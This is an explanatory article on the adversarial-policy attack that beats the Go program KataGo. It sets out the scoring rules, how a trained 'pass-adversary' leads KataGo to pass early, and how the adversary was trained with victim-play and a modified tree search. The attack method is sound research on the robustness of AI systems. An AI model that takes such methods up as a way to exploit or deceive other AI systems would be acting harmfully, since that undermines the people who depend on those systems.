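# The pass-based exploit of KataGo under Tromp-Taylor scoring rules

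## What are the rules of Go, and what is KataGo?

The pass-based exploit is a way of beating KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, by getting it to stop playing before it has secured its territory. In November 2022, a group at MIT, UC Berkeley and FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, reported training a program, the pass-adversary, to do this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that it won more than 99% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, although human amateurs beat the pass-adversary easily. Go players objected that KataGo would have won those games under human rules, because two people would have removed the pass-adversary's hopeless stones before counting. The researchers replied that KataGo had lost under the rules for computer play that it had trained on and that they had configured it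 to use. The disagreement is about how a game of Go ends and who decides which stones count.

### Stones, passes and the count

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid that normally measures 19 by 19. Black moves first. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures it and removes it from the board. Stones otherwise stay where they are. (A further rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, which stops the players from recapturing the same stone forever.)

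A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Passing early in the game wastes a turn. Near the end, when no move gains anything, a player passes to signal that there is nothing left to do.

When the game ends, the players count their points. Under area scoring, the method used in the KataGo experiments, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection surrounded only by their stones. White also gets a fixed number of points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. Wang and colleagues set komi at 6.5, and the half point prevents ties.

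Most games end with some stones on the board that could not avoid capture if play continued. Players call these dead stones. Capturing them would take many dull moves, so after the two passes the players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they cannot agree, they play on until the position is clear, or a referee decides.

### The Tromp-Taylor rules

John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote a version of the rules of Go that leaves out this conversation. *The game of Go* (Tromp, 2014) lists ten short rules, and the scoring rule depends on one defined word, "reach". An empty point reaches a color if there is a path from it to a stone of that color, moving up, down or sideways through empty points only. A player's score is the number of points occupied by stones of the player's color plus the number of empty points that reach only that color. Empty points that reach both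 colors count for neither player.

This rule makes no exception for dead stones, so every stone on the board at the end counts as alive. Suppose White has walled off six points in a corner, two rows of three, and a black stone sits on the edge in the middle of the outer row. The stone cannot survive, so human players would remove it and give White all six points. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, Black gets one point for the stone, and White gets nothing for the five empty points because each of them reaches both the black stone and the white wall. The margin shifts by seven points, which is more than the komi.

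White can easily prevent this by capturing the stone before passing. That takes three moves, one for each of the stone's liberties. Once nothing else on the board is worth playing for, these moves don't lower White's score, because under area scoring a white stone inside White's own territory counts for one point, the same as the empty point it covers. Tromp-Taylor scoring therefore gives the same result as human scoring if both players capture their opponent's dead stones before passing, but a different result if a player passes with some still on the board.

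Programs need a rule of this kind because they play millions of games against themselves in training, and every game must produce a result without a referee. Having the players agree on which stones are dead would not help much, because judging whether a group can survive is one of the harder skills in Go, and a program at the start of its training does not have it. The Tromp-Taylor count requires only a search for paths across the final board, which takes no judgment.

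In the comments under the rules, Tromp offers a practical amendment for human players. After two passes, the players may agree on which stones to remove. If they disagree, play can resume, and the game ends as it stands only after four passes in a row. This gives a person who passes too early another chance, whereas the second pass is final under the unamended rules. Taylor, in a commentary on the same page, defends separating the rules from the comments. He says the core rules are those that "a computer or game-theoretician needs to know", while the comments deal with the convenience and impatience of live players.

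### Groups that can never be captured

A program can prove that some stones are safe from capture. The standard example is a group with two eyes, which are separate empty points that the group completely surrounds. In the diagram below, B is a black stone, W is a white stone, and a dot is an empty point. The top and left sides are edges of the board.

```
.  B  .  B  W
B  B  B  B  W
W  W  W  W  W
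```

The black string has two liberties left, marked by the two dots. To capture it, White would have to fill both, one after the other. The rules forbid White from playing on either dot, because the new stone would have no liberties and Black would still have one. White therefore cannot capture the string even if Black passes on every turn for the rest of the game. The corner gives Black eight points, six for the stones and two for the eyes.

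On the KataGo project's rules page, a group with this property is called pass-alive, meaning that the opponent cannot capture it with any number of consecutive moves, even if the owner never replies. This is stricter than being alive in the ordinary sense. If Black's group surrounded four empty points in a row instead of two separate eyes, most players would call it alive, because Black can answer a white stone in the row by playing next to it and splitting the space into two eyes. But the group would not be pass-alive, because White could fill the row and capture everything if Black always passed.

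Pass-alive territory is the space that pass-alive groups enclose. A region counts as Black's, even if it contains white stones, when every black string on its border is pass-alive and all of its points, or all but one, are next to a pass-alive black group. The second condition prevents White from ever living inside, because White would need two eyes there and an eye must be a point that touches no black stone.

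David Benson published an algorithm in 1976 that computes which groups are pass-alive. It starts with all the strings of one color and all the regions they enclose, and treats a region as vital to a string when every empty point in the region is a liberty of that string. It removes each string that has fewer than two vital regions, then each region that borders a removed string, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The remaining strings are pass-alive. In the diagram, the black string has two vital regions of one point each, so it stays. A string around one row of four points has only one region, so the algorithm removes it at the first step. The algorithm is quick and involves no judgment about likely play, which is why Wang and colleagues could build it into their scoring, a variant of Tromp-Taylor that removes enemy stones from pass-alive territory before the count.

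### KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) adapted the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, to use far less computation. KataGo started with random moves and trained without human games. Its main training run lasted 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced about 4.2 million games. By the end, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had needed roughly fifty times the computation.

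KataGo is built around a neural network that takes as input the position, the recent moves (including which of the last five were passes), the komi, the rules in force and a few precomputed features, including the pass-alive areas of both sides. The network has several outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability to every legal next move, including a pass. Wu had to compute the probability of a pass separately, from summary values for the whole board, because a pass has no location. The value head estimates the chance of winning. Other outputs predict the final score and who will own each point, and Wu found that training on them made the network learn faster.

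KataGo normally does not play straight from the policy head. It first runs a tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and works down the tree, choosing at every position the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, which it adds. $V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far beyond move $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has already gone that way. The sum runs over all the moves available at that position.

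The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times. A move with a probability of 0.6 that it has tried 80 times gets a bonus of about 0.08, while a move with a probability of 0.05 that it has tried four times gets 0.11. If their evaluations were equal, the search would try the second move next. Given enough steps, search can therefore correct a mistake by the policy head. The number of visits is the number of positions the search examines before a move. After the search, KataGo plays one of the moves it tried most, usually the one it tried most often. "No search" means that KataGo takes its move from the policy head alone.

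KataGo trains by playing against itself using search. The value head learns to predict who won each game, and the policy head learns to predict how much of the search went to each move. As the network improves, its searches get stronger and give it better results to imitate. Wu ran a full search on only a quarter of the turns, capped at 600 positions at first and 1,000 later, and used only those turns as training examples. A new network replaced the old one in self-play once it had won at least 100 of 200 test games against it.

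The probability the policy head gives to a pass therefore reflects how often the search favored passing in similar self-play positions. KataGo had many examples of passing to learn from, because Wu did not let it resign in training and every game ran to its end. He also added a tiny bias toward passing where a pass and further play would lead to the same score. The positions came almost entirely from games between copies of KataGo. Wu knew that this range was narrow, so he mixed in some unusual positions. In 5% of games, for instance, the program branched off early by picking the best of a handful of random moves. He wanted KataGo to cope with the mistakes that turn up in human games, but nothing in the procedure was designed to prepare it for an opponent that deliberately plays badly in whatever way most confuses it.

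Volunteers have continued the training since Wu's first runs. By 2022 the strongest network, which Wang and colleagues call Latest, had been trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 513 for the original. They estimate that it plays at the level of a top-100 European player without search. The public training run is still going, and was described on the KataGo training site on 15 September 2026 as fast and healthy with new models built on the transformer, the network design behind large language models.

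### The versions of the paper

The researchers' paper has several versions, and their figures do not all concern the same attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version, appeared on 1 November 2022 and was presented at two workshops at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its only attack relied on the early pass, and its abstract attributes the wins to KataGo ending the game at a moment that favored its opponent. Both workshop abstracts give a win rate above 99% against KataGo without search. Against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman", the Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop abstract gives a rate above 80%, while the other workshop abstract gives one above 50%.

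In revisions, the team changed "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman" in the paper's title and added Kellin Pelrine, its Go expert, as an author. It also added a second exploit, the cyclic attack, which it found after forbidding KataGo to pass early. This version appeared in 2023 at ICML, another of the field's main conferences. Its abstract gives the cyclic attack's win rate, which is above 97% against KataGo with superhuman amounts of search. For the pass-adversary, the revised paper reports a 99.9% win rate against Latest with no search.

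## How does the adversary win, and why does KataGo pass?

The pass-adversary wins when the game ends while the score favors it, and it doesn't have to capture anything or win a fight. It needs a corner with none of KataGo's stones in it, a few of its own stones in the area KataGo has surrounded, and a pass from KataGo while those stones are still on the board.

### A typical game

According to the researchers' project page *Pass attack*, the pass-adversary usually walls off one corner of the 19×19 board and lets KataGo take the rest. It also places stones inside KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them. In the sample game in Wang and colleagues' paper, the pass-adversary plays Black. Its corner is at the bottom right, and its scattered stones lie in KataGo's territory at the top left.

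A human player would say that KataGo is winning this position easily. KataGo evaluates it the same way and passes instead of capturing the pass-adversary's scattered stones. The pass-adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and Tromp-Taylor rules score the board as it stands. The empty points in the corner reach only the pass-adversary's stones, so they count for the pass-adversary. The empty points in KataGo's much larger area reach stones of both colors, so they count for neither player.

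The corner counts for Black only because KataGo, playing White, has no stones in it. In a sample game, even one white stone there, however hopeless, would have given White the win by komi. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's authors, explained this in a November 2022 Reddit discussion. He was replying to Kellin Pelrine, who was then questioning the result and later joined the team. Gleave agreed with Pelrine that the black corner was no more pass-alive than KataGo's territory.

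The pass-adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, and it wins on all of them by getting KataGo to pass early. Wang and colleagues found that on boards of 12×12 and smaller, it sometimes plays around the edge instead of mainly in one corner. So playing in the corner is its usual method on a full-size board, but other arrangements can also get KataGo to pass.

### The count on a small board

An invented 9×9 position shows how far the result can shift. Black is the pass-adversary and White is KataGo. The diagram uses the same symbols as before but shows the whole board.

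```
.  .  .  .  B  .  .  B  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  W  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  W  W  W  W
B  .  .  .  .  W  B  B  B
.  .  .  W  W  W  B  .  .
.  .  .  W  B  B  B  .  .
B  .  .  W  B  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  W  B  .  .  .  .
```

Nine black stones form a wall around 12 empty points at the bottom right. Four more black stones sit alone on the top and left edges. White has 11 stones against Black's wall and one at the upper left. The other 44 points are empty. Black has played 13 stones and White 12, so it is White's turn.

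Assume that White could capture all four lone black stones if play continued. (With this much open space, a good player might try to save some of them, but the example is only about counting.) White passes, then Black passes. Each of the 44 empty points outside the corner has a path to both a lone black stone and a white stone, so it counts for neither player. White scores only for its stones and komi. Black scores for its stones and the 12 points in the corner, and wins by 6.5.

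Two people would agree that the four lone stones are dead and remove them. The 48 empty points outside the corner would then reach only White's stones, because White's wall separates them from Black's points, and White would win by 45.5.

| How the position is counted | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Tromp-Taylor, as the board stands | 13 stones + 12 points = 25 | 12 stones + 6.5 komi = 18.5 |
| Dead stones removed first | 9 stones + 12 points = 21 | 12 stones + 48 points + 6.5 komi = 66.5 |
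| Tromp-Taylor, with one white stone moved into the corner | 13 stones = 13 | 12 stones + 6.5 komi = 18.5 |

Black would also win under the modified Tromp-Taylor rules used in the experiments, because White's stones are not pass-alive. If White passed on every turn, Black could fill the open area and capture those stones.

White would have to capture all four lone stones, because a single one is enough to keep the empty points in the whole area from counting for White. If only one of the four were on the board, Black would still win 22 to 18.5.

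The last row of the table illustrates Gleave's point about the corner. If the white stone at the upper left were instead on any of the 12 empty points at the bottom right, the other 11 would reach both colors, so Black would lose them. Neither player would have any territory, and White would win 18.5 to 13.

### What KataGo predicted

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games between the pass-adversary and Latest playing without search. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three without passing. The pass-adversary won 98.8% of the games in this sample, slightly less than the 99.9% that the paper reports from 1,048 games.

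In all 250 games, the value head put Latest's chance of winning above 99.5% after Latest's last move, but Latest won only 1.2% of them. The network also predicted that Latest would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.26. That is an error of about 221 points on a 361-point board. The researchers note that passing would be reasonable for a player who really was that far ahead.

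KataGo does not use its value head when it plays without search, so the value head's mistake did not cause the pass. But the policy and value heads share most of the network, and both were wrong. The policy head favored a pass, and the value head then rated the resulting position as almost certainly won. This suggests that the network evaluated the whole position incorrectly, rather than only choosing a bad move.

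The pass-adversary's network predicted the results of the same games accurately. Wang and colleagues compared the two networks' predictions on the pass-adversary's second-to-last move using the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and result. The error was 3.18 for the pass-adversary and 49,742 for KataGo. The paper gives no unit, but the figures fit errors measured in points. The square root of 49,742 is about 223, close to the 221-point gap above, and the square root of 3.18 is less than 2. The pass-adversary also predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time, almost exactly its actual rate.

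The researchers take this as evidence that neural networks are capable of judging such positions. That seems right, especially as the pass-adversary's network is much smaller than KataGo's. But it is not a fair comparison of skill, because the pass-adversary learned from thousands of games of exactly this kind, while KataGo's network had not trained on any games against it.

### Why the network misjudges these positions

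Wang and colleagues conjecture that the network's predictions are unreliable in games against the pass-adversary because these games are very different from the self-play games KataGo learned from. David Wu, KataGo's author, took a similar view in the Reddit discussion, where he called the positions "massively-out-of-distribution", meaning far outside the range of the training data.

KataGo's training method makes this plausible. Two equally strong players will rarely reach a board on which one holds a single corner and the other holds everything else, with hopeless stones scattered through it. The value head may also have been trained on few games in which a bad pass was played and lost. KataGo searches when it plays itself, and the search would usually have found the opponent's answering pass and chosen another move. This is an inference from the method, as Wang and colleagues did not count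 how often positions of this kind occur in self-play.

Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors, attributed more of the failure to the network. In a discussion of the paper's first version on the forum LessWrong, he pointed out that KataGo would have lost the sample games under any of its area-scoring rules. With enough search, KataGo recognizes that the pass loses, and its network learns to imitate its searches. He concluded that the exploit had triggered a failure that the network "was trained to avoid".

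A commenter replied that the network could in principle have learned this from its training, but that such positions may have been too rare for it to learn much. On this account, KataGo applies the scoring rule correctly when it looks ahead, but the network's initial evaluation does not indicate a problem. Wang and the commenter agreed that the network gets these positions wrong, but disagreed about whether its training had given it a reasonable chance to get them right. Counting similar positions in the self-play games would help decide that.

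Pelrine suggested a different cause. In some sample games, he had noticed that two black moves in a row could capture something or change which groups a human player would call safe. The local positions were ordinary and could come up in a real game. He wondered whether KataGo had learned to give away territory it did not need to win, and was doing the same here with territory it did need. Gleave thought this quite possible. He said KataGo mainly tries to maximize its chance of winning, so when it estimates a very large lead, it would give up some points for what looks like a surer win.

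One difficulty for this idea is that KataGo's objective gives some weight to the score. A LessWrong commenter described the objective as roughly winning probability plus a small amount for the margin, so KataGo has some reason to keep points even when it is far ahead. Pelrine proposed checking whether KataGo's passes in self-play ever change the score, even when they don't change the winner. If they did, the early pass would look like a habit that is harmless in training and loses games only when KataGo's estimate of its lead is badly wrong. The 250-game analysis covers only games against the pass-adversary, so it does not answer this question.

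Wu asked what kind of weakness the pass-adversary had found. It might resemble a well-known weakness of image classifiers, which can be fooled by tiny, deliberate changes to a picture, a problem that training has never fully removed. Or KataGo might have had too little practice with these positions, which more training would easily fix. Wu suggested training the network on them, both to avoid the first pass and to predict the opponent's answering pass, and then attacking the new network. If a slightly adjusted adversary could beat it again, the problem would look more like the one with images, but if the network also resisted new attacks, lack of practice would be the better explanation.

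### Is the trick simple?

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the pass-adversary follows a simple plan or depends on something subtler, such as a particular pattern of stones that confuses the network. They wrote four scripted opponents, based loosely on how the pass-adversary plays:

- Edge plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- Spiral also works inward from the edge, but plays its moves in a fixed counterclockwise order.
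- Random plays any legal move, with equal probability.
- Mirror reflects the opponent's last move across a diagonal of the board. If that point is taken, it plays the nearest legal one.

Whenever KataGo passes, each script checks whether passing in reply would win the game, and passes if so.

Edge did best, winning 45% of its games when Latest played Black without search. The researchers also tried the scripts on cp127, an older and smaller network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Without search, cp127 lost every game to both Edge and Random. An opponent can therefore exploit KataGo's passing without any training, and against cp127 it can do so by playing at random.

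The scripts win differently from the pass-adversary. According to Wang and colleagues, the scripts usually win because of komi and almost never win as Black. The counting rule explains why. Suppose stones of both colors lie all over the board, so no empty point counts for either player, and nobody has captured anything. Each player's score is then their number of stones, plus komi for White. If KataGo is Black and passes, both players have placed the same number of stones, so White wins by 6.5. If KataGo is White and passes, Black has placed one more stone but still loses by 5.5. A script that only scatters stones can therefore win as White, but it has no way to overcome komi as Black.

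The pass-adversary gets the rest of the points it needs from its corner. It wins with either color, often by more than 50 points, so it has learned more than how to scatter stones across the board.

There is also some evidence that the details of the pass-adversary's play matter. Late in its training, it beat Latest almost every time but won only about 22% of its games against cp127, both without search. This would be odd if it only followed a simple plan, since cp127 loses even to random moves. Wang and colleagues say the pass-adversary overfitted to Latest, meaning that it adapted to the habits of that one network. They do not identify the habits. The adversary's success may depend on where it places its stones, how it gets KataGo to pass at the right time, or both.

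Early in the Reddit discussion, Pelrine wrote that a human could seemingly mimic the attack easily, so he suspected it exploited how the rules were documented and implemented more than the model itself. He cited no games in which a person had mimicked it. After Gleave explained the scoring, Pelrine thought more was going on than an exploit of the rules.

The scripted opponents do not settle the question either. None of the four scripts walls off a corner, the most visible part of the pass-adversary's strategy, so their lower win rates do not show that a simple corner strategy would fail. A script that built a corner, scattered a few stones elsewhere and waited for a pass would be a more direct test. If it won as often as the pass-adversary with either color, the trick would be simple, but if it failed, the exact placement or order of the moves would probably matter.

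### The pass-adversary against a person

The pass-adversary does not play Go well. Tony Wang, a novice, won both games he played against it, by 314.5 points as White and 253.5 as Black, according to the project's page *Human games*. The largest possible win for White is 367.5 points, which is every point on the board plus komi.

The games lasted 428 and 473 moves, both more than the number of points on the board, which is possible only because captures free up points for new stones. Wang evidently kept playing long after KataGo would have passed.

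The pass-adversary beats KataGo when KataGo plays without search. KataGo also beats strong amateurs at that setting, yet a novice beats the pass-adversary. The researchers looked for this kind of loop because it distinguishes an exploit from ordinary progress. A program that reliably beat KataGo by playing better Go would also beat novices.

The researchers acknowledge that the pass-adversary used an inaccurate model of Wang. It plans its moves by predicting its opponent's replies, and in these games it predicted Wang's as if he were Latest playing with one visit. It therefore planned for an opponent who would often pass, and Wang did not. The researchers expect that it would have lost even with an accurate model of him, since it does poorly against other versions of KataGo. They have not tested this, and two games against one person are a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain margins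 of more than 250 points. A better model also would not help against an opponent who captures the scattered stones before passing, because the pass-adversary is then left with at most its corner, which is far too little to win.

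## How was the adversary trained?

The researchers trained the pass-adversary to win games against KataGo. They did not program it to aim for an early pass; it learned to use the corner, the scattered stones and the pass during training. They had some reason to expect a weakness, because one of them, Michael Dennis, had already constructed a board position that fooled KataGo. The training method is largely KataGo's own, with changes to the opponent and to the way the search predicts the opponent's moves.

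### What the attacker can do

In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and do, the attacker plays one side of the game and makes only legal moves. It can run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but it cannot see the network's weights, the numbers learned in training. The victim never changes, so it cannot learn from its losses.

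These conditions fit anyone who can run a copy of a Go program, whether commercial or open-source. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers set themselves a stricter limit than they had to. Because of that limit, the same attack could work on a program with secret weights, as long as the attacker can query its network.

The threat model comes from research on simulated robots. Earlier attacks on programs trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) had mostly altered the program's input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that such attacks worked on programs playing four Atari games. But an attacker usually can't edit another agent's input directly. A pedestrian, for example, can change a self-driving car's camera image only by moving around in front of it.

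In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues gave the attacker control of an opponent and nothing else. In one of their games, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker stopped it 86% of the time. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary, so seeing the blocker had caused the falls.

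In earlier work, adversaries trained for less than 3% as many time steps as their victims. But those victims were much worse at moving around than people are, so it was unclear whether strong programs had this kind of flaw too. Wang and colleagues chose Go because self-play had produced very strong Go programs. They judged the attack by its training time as well as its win rate, since anyone could eventually beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer.

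### Victim-play

Idealized versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs are not guaranteed to reach one.

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary through "victim-play" instead of self-play. The adversary plays all its games against a fixed victim, KataGo, and learns only from positions where it had the move. They left out the victim's turns because they wanted the adversary to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

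Fixing the victim turns a two-player game into a single-player problem, because the victim's replies become part of the environment. The ideal solution is called a best response. If $\pi_v$ is the victim's way of playing and $u(\pi, \pi_v)$ is the average result of playing $\pi$ against it, a best response is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; u(\pi, \pi_v)$$

This formula does not reward good play against anyone else. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper, which loses every game to a player who always chooses scissors. Victim-play can therefore produce a program that beats KataGo but loses to a novice.

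### How the adversary searches

KataGo's search normally assumes that the opponent would choose moves the way KataGo does. That makes sense in self-play, but here it would mislead the adversary, which would be predicting its own replies instead of KataGo's and could miss a pass that KataGo was about to make. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to use the victim's network on the victim's turns. They call the basic version A-MCTS-S, for "Adversarial Monte Carlo Tree Search: Sample". It works as follows:

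1. Like KataGo's own search, it starts from the current position and works down the tree of continuations, adding one new position each time.
2. At each of the adversary's turns, it follows the move with the highest combination of estimated value and exploration bonus.
3. At each of the victim's turns, it picks a move at random using the probabilities from the victim's policy head. If the policy head gives a pass a probability of 70%, the search follows the pass about 70% of the time.
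4. If it reaches a position in which the game has ended, it uses the actual result as the position's value.
5. After a fixed number of repetitions, 600 in training, the adversary picks its move at random, strongly or weakly favoring the moves that the search explored most, depending on a setting.

The quantity that the search maximizes in step 2 is

$$V(c) + \alpha \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

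Here $x$ is the position in which the adversary must move, and $c$ is the position after a candidate move. As in KataGo's formula, $V(c)$ is an average value and $P(c)$ is a probability from the policy head, in this case the adversary's. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ count the positions in the tree from $x$ and from $c$ onward, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the exploration bonus. The search has no average for an untried move, so it uses the average for $x$ minus an amount that grows as it tries more of the likely alternatives.

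The main difference from KataGo's rule is that the averages and counts leave out positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game has ended. Suppose the tree contains three positions after a candidate move. In the first, it is the victim's turn, and the adversary's value head gives the adversary a 20% chance of winning. In the second, the victim has passed, and the estimate is 60%. In the third, the adversary has passed too and won, so the value is 100%. The search ignores the first position, so $S(c)$ is 2 and $V(c)$ is 80%, whereas the average of all three would be 60%.

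The search probably leaves these positions out because the adversary's network never trains on them, so its estimates there would be unreliable. The exception for finished games is important to this attack because when the victim passes and the adversary passes in reply, the game ends on what would be the victim's turn. Without the exception, the search would discard the result that shows the victim's pass was a mistake.

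A-MCTS-S models KataGo without search almost exactly. It differs only in skipping KataGo's averaging of the policy head's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, because the averaging could increase the computation needed to predict the victim up to eightfold. A-MCTS-S++ includes the averaging.

### Predicting a victim that searches

A-MCTS-S underestimates a victim that uses search, because it predicts the victim's moves from the policy head alone. A-MCTS-R, where R stands for "recursive", fixes this by running the victim's own search every time the adversary's search reaches one of the victim's turns. With the same settings as the real victim, it models the victim perfectly except for randomness in the search, which may lead the real victim to choose a different move.

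The compute needed to predict each of the victim's moves grows in proportion to the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the adversary uses 200 visits and the victim 64. About half of the 200 positions the adversary searches are victim turns, and each of those needs a 64-visit search. Choosing one move therefore takes about 6,500 network evaluations, compared with about 200 for A-MCTS-S.

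The researchers trained the pass-adversary with A-MCTS-S against victims that did not search. They used A-MCTS-R only afterwards, to test the trained adversary against KataGo with search.

### A random start and six opponents

The adversary's network started with random weights because the threat model rules out copying the victim's weights. The researchers also thought a random start would make the adversary more likely to learn to exploit weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly stronger version of KataGo.

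The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks (groups of layers) and 96 channels (features computed for each point on the board). Latest has 40 blocks and 256 channels, and evaluating a position with it takes about 48 times as much computation.

A random network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so wins and losses give it very little to learn from. KataGo's extra outputs, such as the predicted score, help because the network can learn from them even when it loses. The researchers also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. These were six checkpoints, versions of the network that the KataGo project saved during training and published, and all of them played without search. The adversary moved on to the next checkpoint when its win rate passed 50%.

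| KataGo checkpoint | Blocks | Time steps of KataGo training |
|---|---|---|
| 127 (cp127) | 20 | 5.3 billion |
| 200 | 40 | 5.9 billion |
| 300 | 40 | 7.5 billion |
| 400 | 40 | 9.7 billion |
| 469 | 40 | 11.1 billion |
| 505 (Latest) | 40 | 11.8 billion |

The curriculum starts with cp127 to save computation, because it is the strongest KataGo network with 20 blocks. This checkpoint is a quarter of the way through the list of checkpoints, but almost halfway through training measured in time steps. The curriculum includes checkpoint 469 because the team had used it in earlier experiments and wanted to compare results.

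The curriculum requires more access than the threat model strictly allows. An attacker who could query only the current version of a program would have no weaker versions to train against and would need another way to get past the early losses.

The researchers also turned off several features of KataGo's training that they did not need, including handicap games, random changes to komi, and the test that a new network must pass before it replaces the old one.

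### The result and what it cost

The strongest saved version of the adversary won 999 of 1,000 games against Latest without search in the first version of the paper, and 1,047 of 1,048 in the revised version. The researchers compared the saved versions over only 50 games each, so luck may have affected the choice, but it can't explain losing only one of more than 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest pass-adversary needed about 91,800 training games. Training it took the equivalent of 12 days on one Nvidia A6000 graphics processor, which they convert to 20.4 days on a V100, the older model used to measure KataGo's training. They estimate that training the victim, Latest, took at least 15,881 V100 days, so the adversary used about 0.13% as much computation.

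The KataGo figure is an estimate. The researchers took the 6,730 V100 days that the project recorded for an earlier stage of training and scaled this up by the amount of training data produced since then. They assumed that the later data took at least as much computation to produce, because it came from larger networks and longer searches. If KataGo used more computation than estimated, the adversary's share would be smaller. The adversary's 20.4 days cover one training run but not the team's earlier experiments, so finding the exploit took more computation than repeating it would.

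The first version of the paper gives the share as 0.3% and its introduction describes this as computation, but the figure compares time steps, which count how much training data each network processed. The adversary was trained for 34 million time steps and Latest for 11.8 billion. Time steps are a poor measure of compute, because a step takes less compute when the network is smaller and when the games behind it involve less search. Both were true of the adversary, although its search also had to run the victim's larger network on the victim's turns. Measured in games, the adversary's share was about 0.16%. All three figures show that the attack took very little compute compared with training KataGo.

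### Other checkpoints and board sizes

For much of its training, the adversary won more than 90% of its games against both cp127 and Latest. As it continued training against the later checkpoints, its win rate against cp127 fell to the 22% mentioned earlier. Meanwhile, its average winning margin against Latest kept growing, even after it was winning almost every game. It was no longer playing cp127 by then, so training would not have corrected a change that worked against Latest but failed against cp127.

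The researchers also trained a separate adversary against cp127. Each adversary did better against the network it had trained on, even though Latest is the stronger player. The researchers conclude that each checkpoint has its own weaknesses. It is less clear how well an attack trained on one checkpoint works against another. In the first version of the paper, the adversary trained against Latest won 99% of its games against Latest and 80% against cp127 when the victims used little search. That gap is much smaller than one would expect from the 22% figure, and its size may depend on which stage of the adversary's training the researchers tested.

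The pass-adversary trained on every board size from 7×7 to 19×19, so its wins on all of them are not evidence that the attack carries over to unfamiliar sizes. About 35% of its training games were on 19×19 boards, and only 1% each were on 7×7 and 8×8. A configuration mistake swapped the komi for 8×8 and 9×9 boards during training, but the adversary still won on both sizes.

### An earlier exploit of the same kind

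Wang and colleagues do not claim their method as a conceptual breakthrough. The closest earlier work is *Approximate Exploitability* by Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2020), who wanted to measure how badly a game-playing program could lose to an opponent designed to beat it. Computing an exact best response is impossible in a game as large as Go, so they trained an approximate one. Like Wang and colleagues' method, theirs uses AlphaZero-style training against a fixed opponent and predicts that opponent's moves during the search using the opponent's own policy. The result is a lower limit on the program's weakness, since a better-trained adversary might exploit it further.

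Wang and colleagues added the curriculum of checkpoints and the option of simulating the victim's search. In the first version of their paper, they said their main contribution was beating a much stronger victim. The AlphaZero-style program that Timbers and colleagues attacked had won all its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, which showed only that it was at least as good as a strong amateur. Wang and colleagues presumed that the program in a 2022 revision of the same work was weaker still. After corresponding with Timbers and colleagues, they changed their estimate to between the level of the top 300 human players and slightly better than any human, so the difference between the two victims may be smaller than they first thought.

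Timbers and colleagues found that their adversary also won at Go by exploiting how the game is scored at the end. They note that human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the games as wins for AlphaZero. Unlike the pass-adversary, theirs waited until the board was nearly full before passing. AlphaZero predicted that it was winning until the game ended.

They attribute the exploit to both the network and the search. AlphaZero's policy head gave passing a very low probability, so the search did not consider a pass until the very end of the game. When it did, the value head rated the pass as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered that estimate to 0.23, but by then the pass had received so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway. With more search, their program was still exploitable, but the adversary took much longer to find an exploit.

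## How much search does KataGo need to resist the attack?

KataGo needs very little search. According to the latest figures, the pass-adversary wins almost every game when KataGo plays without search, loses most games when KataGo examines 16 positions before each move, and wins none once KataGo examines 32. The first version of the paper put the amount of search needed several times higher.

### Looking two passes ahead

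It takes only two moves to expose the mistake. KataGo passes, then the pass-adversary passes, which ends the game. When the search reaches a finished game, it uses the actual score instead of the network's mistaken evaluation. But with little search, KataGo "does not have the foresight" to avoid the pass, as Tony Wang put it.

That line is only two moves long, but the search still has to select it. The search uses KataGo's own policy head to predict the opponent's replies. A player who is far behind has little reason to end the game, and the network evaluates the pass-adversary as far behind. The policy head may therefore give the opponent's pass a low probability, in which case the search examines other replies first.

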